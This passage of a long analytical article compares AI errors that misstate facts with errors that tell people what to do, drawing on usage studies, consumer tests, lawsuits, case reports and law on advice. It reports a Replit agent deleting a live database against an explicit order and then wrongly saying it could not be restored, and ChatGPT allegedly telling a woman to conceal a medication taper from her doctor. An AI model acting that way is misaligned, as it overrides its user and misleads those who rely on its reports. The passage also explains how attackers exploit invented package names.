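| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

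Severe distortion of beliefs was more than four times as common as severe distortion of actions, but moderate distortion of actions was about twice as common as moderate distortion of beliefs. The definitions probably explain much of this reversal. One conversation in which Claude invents a fact can count as severe distortion of beliefs, while severe distortion of actions requires someone to give up control over large parts of their life. The table therefore can't show which kind of error is more common.

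#### How far action distortion overlaps with directive error

Unlike directive error, which concerns whether a choice is bad, action distortion concerns who makes it. If a user asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend and sends them unchanged, that would count as action distortion even if the messages were kind and delighted her. The kidney patient who asks once about a dose and reads "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" has received a dangerous directive, but she has hardly handed over a value-laden decision, so her conversation might be rated as mild action distortion or none. The rating scale puts help with technical tasks in the lowest category, so it would not count the case of a programmer who loses a day's work because Claude told him to run `git reset --hard`.

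Some directives also appear in the other categories. The examples of value judgment distortion include Claude telling people "you must leave" or "block them" after labelling a partner manipulative. Within action distortion, direct commands were less common than complete scripts, such as a break-up message ready to send. Even without an instruction, a script given in answer to "what should I say?" specifies one thing to do, so it is a directive under the definition used here.

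The differences between topics need the same caution. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about healthcare or about society and culture. (Anthropic's chart shows slightly higher figures, including about 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was about 3% for law and government, 1.2% for business and finance, and close to zero for software, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. These figures combine the three types of distortion, so they don't show where people were most likely to hand over actions. The low figure for software also doesn't mean that Claude's instructions to programmers were safe, because the study didn't look for that kind of mistake.

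#### Signs that people had acted

In a few conversations, users said something suggesting that the distortion had actually happened. Sharma and colleagues found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. They looked for these signs only where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, and found them in roughly 10% of the conversations they checked for reality distortion and 2% of those they checked for action distortion.

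Some people with distorted beliefs cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracies that Claude had appeared to confirm. A false description can thus lead to drastic action, although the categories don't separate users whom Claude told to act from users who drew their own conclusions. In the cases of action distortion, people typically sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, then came back upset, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition."

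Harmful actions and false beliefs were detected differently, so the figures do not mean that false beliefs are five times as likely to cause harm. For actions, the main sign was regret expressed in the same conversation, so someone who sent a disastrous message and never returned to Claude would not count. But a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may announce it in the next message. Sharma and colleagues regard both figures as likely underestimates.

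They also found that signs of real consequences were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or had become emotionally attached to it. This is consistent with deference making users more likely to act on what Claude says and less likely to check it. But users who defer to Claude may differ from others in many ways, including how much they say about their lives, so deference may not be the cause.

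### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion.

The pattern changed once people appeared to have acted. Approval fell below average for actions and value judgments but stayed above average for false beliefs. People who regretted sending a message were unhappy with Claude, while people who had ended a friendship over an imaginary plot were often still grateful.

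Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. Regret was one of the main signs of action distortion, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. People who followed Claude's script and were pleased with the result would not have entered the group. So the lower ratings don't show that users generally turn against advice after following it.

The result for false beliefs is harder to explain, and it suggests a real difference between the two kinds of error. Someone who follows a bad instruction may soon see the consequences and learn from them, although this doesn't undo a message they have already sent. Someone with a false belief can mistake its consequences for further proof. For example, a person who wrongly believes a friend is plotting against them may accuse the friend and take the angry reaction as confirmation.

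It also means that ratings given straight after an answer are a poor guide to both kinds of error, which matters because developers train models on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on such preferences favours these answers. However, the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, not to one piece of advice. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential increased over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

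### Recommending a risky shop

A test of shopping advice comes closer to separating the two kinds of error because it recorded what chatbots did with the same sort of mistake. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. It looked for links to sites that impersonated a brand, sold suspected fakes or had been abandoned, since a scammer can take over an abandoned address.

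About 9% of the answers contained a risky site, as Antipov (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The chatbots handled these sites in different ways:

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of answers containing one |
|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% |
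| Showed it without a warning | 34% |
| Warned against it | 9% |

About one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine. That answer contained both a false statement and a directive error, and a shopper who believed the statement would hardly have needed the recommendation to shop there.

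The 34% is harder to classify. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives some of the questions, including "What are the top websites for buying" a particular brand. A site listed in reply is effectively a recommendation, even without praise. The same link in reply to "What are their regional websites?" is closer to a description. Counting only explicit recommendations would therefore understate how often the chatbots sent shoppers to a risky site.

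The 57% also reflects the questions. Podqi asked where to buy things, so it is unsurprising that most answers told people where. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky links most often, in 16% of answers, sometimes because the chatbot had invented a regional shop that the brand didn't have. Podqi wrote the questions and has a commercial interest in the problem. The risky share fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the exact figures may soon be out of date.

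The test measures how often chatbots make each kind of mistake but not what people do next, so nobody knows how many shoppers would have clicked on these links, or whether they would have bought less from a site that appeared without a recommendation. But the test does show that it is practical to record whether an answer recommended, mentioned or warned against something. This record includes differences that a count of links alone would miss. For example, ChatGPT had a higher rate of risky links than Gemini, but it warned about them in 24% of the answers where they appeared, more often than the other two chatbots.

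### Asking people whether advice has harmed them

Pollsters can ask people directly about the consequences of AI errors. In July 2026, Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults for the price-comparison service Uswitch. Of the 837 who had turned to AI for advice, 23% said a chatbot had given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". In its announcement, Uswitch extrapolated this to more than five million people harmed across the country.

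About 190 people in the survey reported a problem. Embarrassment or upset was the most common, at 30%, followed by financial loss at 25%, health scares at 24% and damaged relationships at 21%. The estimate that 1.3 million people have lost money is therefore based on fewer than 50 answers. People also had to judge for themselves that the advice was wrong and that it had caused the problem. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that some of those with false beliefs would not have realised their beliefs were false.

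The survey question can't separate directive errors from informational ones, because people use "advice" for both. A tenant who missed a court deadline would answer yes whether the chatbot had said "You have 30 days" or "Wait three weeks before you file." A better survey would ask what the chatbot had said, whether it had told the person to do something, and whether they had checked before acting. Opinium asked all 2,000 adults about checking, and 18% said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without consulting anyone else. But Uswitch's published results don't show whether these were the people who came to harm.

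## Documented cases in medicine, law, finance and code

Hospital case reports, court documents and published tests sometimes record what a chatbot told the people who say it harmed them, which surveys rarely do. When these sources are detailed enough, readers can trace what someone asked, how the AI answered, who could have caught the mistake and what happened next.

### Bromide instead of table salt

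A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) traces his symptoms to sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used for three months in place of table salt (sodium chloride). His blood bromide level was more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range.

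A man read about the harms of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what ChatGPT answered. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

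The answer the man read may have contained no false statement. Eichenberger and colleagues think it probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. The answer was an accurate but dangerously incomplete description if he asked a general question about chemistry, but an instruction if he asked what to put on his food.

Later news coverage made the case sound more like an instruction. In August 2025, Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that, by the man's account, ChatGPT said chloride can be swapped for bromide. A year later, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* said that the chatbot "suggested he swap" the two, and that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The case report supports neither detail. A count of directive errors based on the later article would include this case, although no new evidence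 had appeared.

A doctor or pharmacist would probably have stopped him, but he could buy sodium bromide without speaking to either. He recovered during three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left. He seems to have made the decision himself, and having to make it did not lead him to check. His case is a reason to doubt that descriptions are safe just because they leave the decision to the reader.

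### A lawsuit over epilepsy medication

The second medical case involves much more explicit instructions, but most of the details are allegations. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to control her epilepsy. She died in February 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon had told Wan it was eliminating her job. She worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech and wanted to be more fluent in interviews. On January 16 she allegedly began a plan from GPT-4o to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reported that, according to the lawsuit, no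 doctor had recommended this. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of her recovery.

Comparing the original plan with a reference source might not have exposed the mistake. The drug's US label warns against stopping abruptly and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the plan lasted 25 days. But the label doesn't establish that a particular patient should stop at all. That decision depended on Wan's medical history and the risk of more seizures. If the allegations are true, the most serious error was the instruction to stop without a doctor's supervision, whether or not any statement about the drug was false.

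Wan's doctor's appointment on January 29 was a chance to catch the error, but ChatGPT had allegedly advised her not to mention that she was reducing her dose. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and the complaint says ChatGPT praised her for it. In the formula for expected harm, an instruction to hide a plan from a doctor directly lowers *c*, the chance that someone catches the error in time, and can do so even if the patient is worried enough to want a second opinion.

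Wan seems to have been worried, but she took her concerns to ChatGPT, which had allegedly produced the plan. The New York Times found at least 158 occasions in the logs when she raised concerns with it about reducing the drug, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not.

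False descriptions may also have made the instructions more persuasive. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange from the Times article, apparently about an antidepressant. Wan asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that." It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and said some doctors tolerated it. Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard the term. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so the English quotations may sound more or less forceful than what she read.

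The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, a test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood, while the laboratory range was 3 to 14. That suggests she had little of the drug in her body, but it doesn't prove that reducing the drug killed her. People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medication, and Dupré reports that Wan began having seizures almost daily around 2021. No court has yet ruled on whether the reduction contributed to her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told the Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o on February 13, about a day after she died.

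### Invented court decisions

A lawyer can turn a false description into an action by filing it in court. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to counter this argument, and it supplied several that didn't exist.

According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 opinion in the case, Schwartz then asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, one of the decisions it had given him, was real, and it answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief without checking the cases. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find several of them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and required them to write to the real judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the invented opinions.

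ChatGPT's claim that "*Varghese* is a real case" was an informational error. ChatGPT didn't have to tell Schwartz to cite the case, because he had asked for cases to cite. Either lawyer could have found the mistake by searching for the decisions in a legal database. Schwartz did check, but like Wan he asked the same chatbot that had given him the answer. A second answer from the same system is weak evidence, since whatever caused the first mistake may cause it again.

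The invented cases wasted the court's and Avianca's time and embarrassed the lawyers. The passenger would probably have lost even if his lawyers had cited real decisions, because Judge Castel dismissed the lawsuit for being filed too late.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. Reporters at the news outlet The Markup tested it the following spring. In one exchange quoted by Quartz, they asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. The chatbot replied, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." The city has banned landlords from rejecting tenants for this reason since 2008, with some exceptions.

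The reply is an informational error about the law. It doesn't tell landlords to reject anyone, so it isn't a directive as defined here, but it does give them permission. A landlord who already wants to turn away a tenant on rental assistance now has one less reason not to. Hashemi found that people were more willing to follow advice that matched their preferences, which suggests that this sort of permission could be dangerous even without a recommendation.

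The landlord could face a legal complaint, but the tenant could lose a home without ever seeing the chatbot. Judging the error only by whether it leaves the reader worse off would therefore miss some of the harm. The Markup asked its questions to test the chatbot, so they don't show that any landlord rejected someone because of the answer.

City officials could have protected every user at once by correcting the chatbot or taking it offline. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that they left it running. The chatbot's page warned owners to check its information and not to use its responses as "legal or professional advice" (The City, 2024). But the city had promised "trusted information" when it announced the chatbot. Business owners had little reason to check the answers if they believed the announcement, and following the warning meant looking up each answer anyway.

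The problems apparently continued. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot seemed unable to provide accurate or consistent information. In January 2026, almost two years after the reporters had exposed its errors, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and planned to shut it down to help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

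### Consumer tests of financial advice

In September 2025 the UK consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Google's AI Overviews answered only 28, so experts at Which? reviewed 228 answers. They rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The rating for ethical responsibility included whether information and suggestions to act came with clear warnings.

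Which? combined the ratings into a score for each tool, from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The scores are not percentages of correct answers, and they don't separate false statements from bad instructions. But Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* also describes individual answers, some of which can be classified as one or the other.

| Topic | What the tool told people | The problem | Type of error |
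|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or delayed flights | Copilot: you are always entitled to a full refund | You aren't always entitled to one | Informational |
| Slow broadband | AI Overviews and Meta AI: you can leave any contract without penalty | That right depends on a voluntary code that not all providers have signed | Informational, but could encourage people to leave |
| "Do I need travel insurance?" | ChatGPT: it is mandatory for Schengen countries, a large group of European states | It isn't mandatory for visitors without a visa, and UK residents don't need one | Informational, but also answers whether to buy |
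| Bad building work | Gemini: withhold money from the builder | This could lead to deadlock or a breach of contract | Directive |
| Investing a "£25k annual ISA allowance" | ChatGPT and Copilot: advice that accepted the figure | The allowance for these tax-free accounts is £20,000 | Directive, based on the user's mistake |

The false statement about travel insurance is easy to mark wrong, but it might cost a traveller only the price of a policy that many would be sensible to buy anyway. The advice to withhold money from a builder contains no obvious factual error, yet it could weaken someone's position in a dispute over thousands of pounds.

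The advice to withhold money from the builder is harder to judge than the mistake about the ISA, which anyone can check by looking up the allowance. Which? advises against withholding money, but a lawyer who had seen the contract might recommend it in some cases. In the ISA question, researchers had deliberately given the wrong allowance to see whether the tools would correct it. Advice on how to invest the money could have been reasonable apart from the amount.

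#### What a failure rate of 57% includes

In a larger test, Saturn, which provides AI to financial advice firms, asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. In September 2026, Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the average failure rate was 88%.

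To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. If a complete answer needs eight items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce a complete answer only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This happens to equal the average pass rate in Saturn's test.

Randall gives the share of failures for four types of mistake. Multiplying each by 57% gives a rough share of all answers.

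| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other incomplete answer | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |

These account for about 64% of the failures, and Randall doesn't say what the rest were. More than half of all failures were omissions, so "wrong 57% of the time" is a misleading description of the results. Omissions can still be serious, though. An explanation of pension withdrawals that leaves out a tax charge is incomplete, but telling someone to withdraw the money now without mentioning the charge could be an expensive directive error.

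Neither test can show how often wrong financial answers take the form of instructions. Saturn's published categories don't separate out the failures that told people to do something, and Which? chose its most striking examples for a press release. Unlike Which?, Saturn also has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of general chatbots, because its customers are financial advisers who compete with them.

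The tests also don't measure losses, because nobody followed the answers. Pearl.com, a professional services platform, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025, and 19%, or about 380 people, said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). In Uswitch's UK survey of the same size, fewer than 50 people reported a financial loss. The countries and questions differed, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

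### Code that doesn't exist

Code is unusual because it is written to be run. A patient who reads "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" has to find, count and swallow the tablets, and may change her mind at any point. A programmer can copy a command from a chatbot and run it in a few seconds without understanding it. This makes code very easy to act on, even when the chatbot presents it only as an example.

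Models sometimes write code that depends on packages (collections of published code) that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of code and checked the packages they named. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models made up more than 205,000 different names. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so today's rates may be quite different.

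An instruction to install a package that the model has invented is both kinds of error, because it falsely implies that the package exists and tells the programmer to do something. Usually the mistake is harmless because the installation fails with an error message. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names the models tend to invent can publish harmful code under one of them and wait for someone to install it.

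This attack works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name appeared every time. An attacker could therefore find promising names by asking the models ordinary programming questions.

The most natural check is to run the command and see whether the package exists, but the installation succeeds once an attacker has published it. To detect the attack, a programmer would have to look at who published the package, how long it has existed and perhaps what the code does. Spracklen and colleagues measured only what models wrote, so their percentages don't show how often programmers installed such packages or were harmed by them.

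### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which could run commands itself. He reported on X that he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

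With an ordinary chatbot, Lemkin would have had to run the command himself. He might have noticed that it would change the database, asked what it did, or remembered that he had forbidden any changes. The agent ran the command without giving him a chance to refuse. In terms of the four stages of automation, it had moved from recommending an action to carrying it out. In the formula, *a* becomes 1 for any command the agent runs, and *c* depends on other protections, such as a rule that stops the agent from changing live data without approval.

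The command wasn't strictly a directive error, because it didn't tell Lemkin to do anything. But the agent then made an informational error when, according to Lemkin, it told him that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes, including automatically separating live databases from development ones. He also said Replit was working on a mode that would let people plan with the agent without it changing their code. Separation limits the damage a wrong command can do, and the planning mode gives the user another chance to reject it, so both can help even if the model knows no more about databases.

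### Time, checking and reversibility

The four fields differ in how quickly an error causes harm, how easy the error is to catch and whether the damage is repairable. The table compares the cases, including some in which nobody is known to have acted on the answer.

| Case | Time before harm | A practical check | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: bromide | Up to three months | Ask a doctor or pharmacist | He recovered after hospital treatment |
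| Medicine: epilepsy drug (alleged) | About four weeks | Tell the doctor; take the blood test | No |
| Law: invented decisions | Weeks | Search a legal database | Partly; lawyers can withdraw a brief, but not the time it wasted |
| Law: rental assistance | Could be immediate for a rejected tenant | Read the city's website | Not always, if the home has gone to someone else |
| Finance: ISA allowance | Could be months | Look up the allowance | Usually, with some paperwork |
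| Finance: withholding money from a builder | Days or weeks | Ask a legal adviser | Partly, if the dispute hasn't gone too far |
| Code: invented package | Seconds, if an attacker has published it | Investigate the publisher and the code | Not reliably; the attacker may have copied passwords |
| Code: deleted database | Seconds | Require approval before the command runs | Yes, because the data could be restored |

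A long delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but only if something alerts them to it. The man who ate bromide developed acne, fatigue and insomnia over three months without realising why. Wan allegedly had seizures, a warning sign that ChatGPT explained away. When code fails, it often produces an error message within seconds, but a destructive command may have finished by then.

People don't always make even easy checks. Two lawyers let invented court decisions reach a judge, although searching for a decision is simple and lawyers have professional reasons to do it. Checking whether to withhold money from a builder is much harder, because the answer depends on the contract and on what the builder does next. Even looking up the name of an invented software package may give false reassurance.

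Whether an error can be reversed depends more on what people have prepared beforehand than on how the error is worded. A company can keep copies of its database and test an agent's commands on data that doesn't matter, which makes some mistakes in code much less harmful than their speed would suggest. A patient has no backup for damaged kidneys, so in medicine it is more important to catch the error before she acts on it.

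The cases differ too much in severity to show whether instructions do more harm than descriptions. The bromide poisoning was severe and may have begun with an accurate description, while the mistake about an ISA allowance led to wrong instructions that could probably be corrected. The alleged advice to Wan suggests a particular danger of instructions, which is that the AI can tell the reader to avoid the people who might catch its mistake.

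### Why cases can't give a rate of harm

Eichenberger and colleagues describe one patient, so their report shows that ChatGPT's answers can lead to bromide poisoning, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people asked about replacing chloride, how many read that bromide was a substitute and how many then ate it.

In the consumer tests, by contrast, Which? and Saturn knew how many answers they had collected, but no ordinary user acted on them. In the formula, these tests can help estimate *p*, the chance that advice is wrong, and the medical cases show how large *s*, the loss, can be. Neither gives a typical value for *a* or *c*.

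Mistakes that people catch usually leave no record. A patient who asks a pharmacist about a dangerous dose that a chatbot suggested, and so doesn't take it, won't appear in a medical journal. A programmer who sees that a suggested package doesn't exist will probably ask for another one. Published cases therefore mostly involve errors that people failed to catch, which makes users look more gullible than they are. These cases also leave out people whom a chatbot correctly told to see a doctor.

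The number of known cases in each field partly reflects who is looking for mistakes. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, and a judge may describe an invented one in a public opinion. If someone follows a chatbot's bad advice about a builder, it may end in a private argument that nobody connects with AI. Finding more legal cases than building disputes therefore wouldn't show that chatbots are worse at law.

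Lawsuits are also a biased source, because complaints are written to persuade a court. By 2025, Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, according to Dupré, and her parents' lawyers had reason to quote the most damaging ones. Explicit instructions are especially striking when quoted, so directive errors may be easier to find in complaints than false descriptions that influenced someone gradually. A fair comparison would have to select conversations before anyone knew their outcomes and follow up with every user, including those who weren't harmed.

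## How the law separates advice from information

Like AI systems, valuers, lawyers and doctors can harm people by getting a fact wrong or by recommending the wrong course of action. Judges and regulators have had to decide whether both mistakes carry the same responsibility. Their rules don't measure harm, but they show where people settling real disputes drew the line between the two mistakes, and whether that line lasted.

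### A duty to inform and a duty to advise

In English law, someone who suffers a loss can sue for *negligence* if the person who caused it owed them a duty of care and was careless. The best-known case on careless information is the House of Lords' *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as SAAMCO. It combined three appeals in which valuers had carelessly overstated the value of a property. The lenders would not have made their loans if they had known the true values. Property prices then fell, which made the lenders' losses much larger, and the valuers objected to paying for the part caused by the fall.

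To explain the problem, Lord Hoffmann described a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor examines it carelessly and tells him it is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would have cancelled if the doctor had been more careful, and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee. The injury would also have happened if the knee had been as fit as the doctor said, so Lord Hoffmann thought the doctor should not have to pay for it.

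He applied the same reasoning to the valuers. According to the summary in Estates Gazette's *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd*, someone with a duty to provide information is responsible only for the consequences of that information being wrong. The Lawyer's *The top 10 cases of 1996* reports that a valuer who agreed only to supply a value owes the lender's actual loss or the gap between the stated and true values, whichever is lower, while one who agreed to advise on whether to lend owes the whole loss.

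Suppose a valuer says a building is worth £1,000,000 when it is worth £800,000. A bank lends £900,000 against it, and the borrower repays nothing. The figures leave out interest and costs.

| Later sale price | Bank's loss | Owed by a valuer who only supplied the value | Owed by a valuer who advised on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £750,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| £500,000 | £400,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |

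In the second row, the bank loses £400,000 whether the valuer took on the job of giving advice or only information. The distinction determines who bears that loss, not its size, so SAAMCO is not evidence that wrong advice does more damage than wrong information.

A later UK Supreme Court case, *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), shows how harsh the rule can be. A businessman called Richard Gabriel had lent a friend £200,000, believing that it would pay to convert a disused heating tower into offices. His solicitor's loan documents wrongly confirmed this, when most of the money was to pay off a bank loan to the friend's company. The project failed, and Gabriel got back only £8,191.56.

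The trial judge awarded him the remaining £191,808.44, but he ended up with no damages. The conversion would have cost far more than £200,000, so he would have lost his money even if his friend had spent it as the documents described. The solicitor had confirmed a false belief about the loan, but nobody had asked him whether the loan was a good idea.

### Asking what the advice was for

Four years later, in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court largely gave up the labels "advice" and "information". The society, a mortgage lender, wanted to use swaps, which are contracts that can protect a lender against changes in interest rates. Regulators required it to hold enough capital to survive a crisis, and the changing value of the swaps could make its accounts look too volatile. In 2006 its accountants, Grant Thornton, said it could use hedge accounting,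 which would remove most of this volatility.

That was wrong, and when the mistake was discovered, the society didn't have enough capital to meet its regulator's requirements and had to close the swaps early. It lost £26.7 million, according to Nelsons' *Supreme Court Seeks To Provide Clarity*.

Grant Thornton never recommended the swaps. The society's managers decided for themselves that the business was attractive and asked Grant Thornton only about the accounting. The Court of Appeal therefore treated this as an information case and rejected the claim.

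The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, writing for the majority, called the distinction "too rigid" and said that cases lie on a spectrum. They asked instead what the advice was for. The society needed to know whether it could afford to hold the swaps, Grant Thornton knew this, and the loss came from the risk the advice was meant to help the society assess. Grant Thornton would not have been responsible for a loss caused by another party to a swap going bankrupt. The court halved the damages because the society's managers had been overambitious, which left Grant Thornton owing £13.4 million, according to New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021).

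Grant Thornton told a client that it could use hedge accounting. This was a statement about accounting rules, but it made the firm liable for a decision it hadn't recommended. Hall, Bell and Golightly, in *SAAMCO and MBS v Grant Thornton*, call information versus advice a "false binary". But the court kept the idea behind the distinction, which is that an adviser who guides the whole decision is responsible for it, while someone who supplies one small part of the material usually isn't.

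Under this approach, the kidney patient's case would have much the same outcome whether a pharmacist told her "400 mg is safe for you" or "Take 400 mg," because either way the pharmacist would know she was asking in order to decide whether to take the tablets. It is less clear how the approach applies to a chatbot, because these court cases involve professionals whom clients had hired for a particular task. A court would first have to decide whether the chatbot's provider owed the user a duty of care.

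### Recommendations to investors

Financial regulators need a definition of advice because advisers have duties that publishers of share prices don't, such as checking that a recommendation suits the customer. In the United States, the main test is whether a reasonable person could see a communication as a "call to action" and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security, such as a share or a bond. The brokers' regulator, now called FINRA, set out this test for online services in 2001. The Securities and Exchange Commission kept the approach in its Regulation Best Interest (2019).

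The more closely a message fits one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. Under the 2001 guidance, a broker doesn't make a recommendation just by letting customers search a library of research. But it does make one if its website asks for a customer's age, finances and tolerance for risk, then shows her particular securities she could buy to meet her goals, even if it doesn't tell her to buy them.

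European Union law defines investment advice as a *personal recommendation*. The firm must either present the recommendation as suitable for the person or base it on that person's circumstances, and it must be a recommendation to do something such as buy, sell or hold a particular investment. The definition excludes recommendations issued only to the public, so a newspaper columnist who tells all readers to sell their bank shares is giving a directive but not a personal recommendation. The UK uses much the same definition for the firms it authorises.

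A description can also count as advice. In *Rubenstein v HSBC* (2012), a customer asked his bank where to keep the money from selling his home until he bought another. An employee suggested an insurance company's bond and wrote that the bank viewed it as the same as cash. The bond was riskier than cash, and the customer lost money in the 2008 financial crisis. The courts rejected the bank's argument that it hadn't advised him, and the Court of Appeal made the bank pay for his loss.

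Strict duties for advisers also discourage some useful help. UK firms that feared crossing the line into advice often gave customers only general information, which left people who couldn't afford a full adviser with little support. In December 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published rules for an intermediate category called *targeted support*. It lets firms make suggestions designed for a group of people in similar situations without fully assessing each person. The invented example of expected harm involved the same trade-off between caution and usefulness.

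### Unlicensed practice of law and medicine

American court staff will usually tell a tenant how to file an answer to an eviction suit, but not what to argue in it. State laws reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers. The definitions vary, but many depend on whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions. Although the book told readers what to do, the court adopted the view that publishing general guidance isn't practising law, because the author has no relationship with any one reader.

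These laws govern who may give advice, not whether the advice is right. An unlicensed person can break them by giving sound advice, and a licensed lawyer's bad advice is instead a matter for a negligence claim. The laws are therefore an imperfect guide to directive errors.

Courts have said little so far about how the laws apply to AI. A law firm sued DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", for practising without a licence. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm hadn't shown any harm to itself, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the service was practising law. In March 2026, an insurer made a similar accusation against OpenAI in an Illinois federal court, over faulty legal advice that ChatGPT had allegedly given a woman (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Practices Law Without A License, Insurer Alleges*).

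More of the recent suits concern medicine, and they rely heavily on how personal the advice was:

| Who sued OpenAI | What ChatGPT allegedly did |
|---|---|
| Scott Winters, a former pastor | Diagnosed a disorder and wrote a personalised recovery plan with specific instructions |
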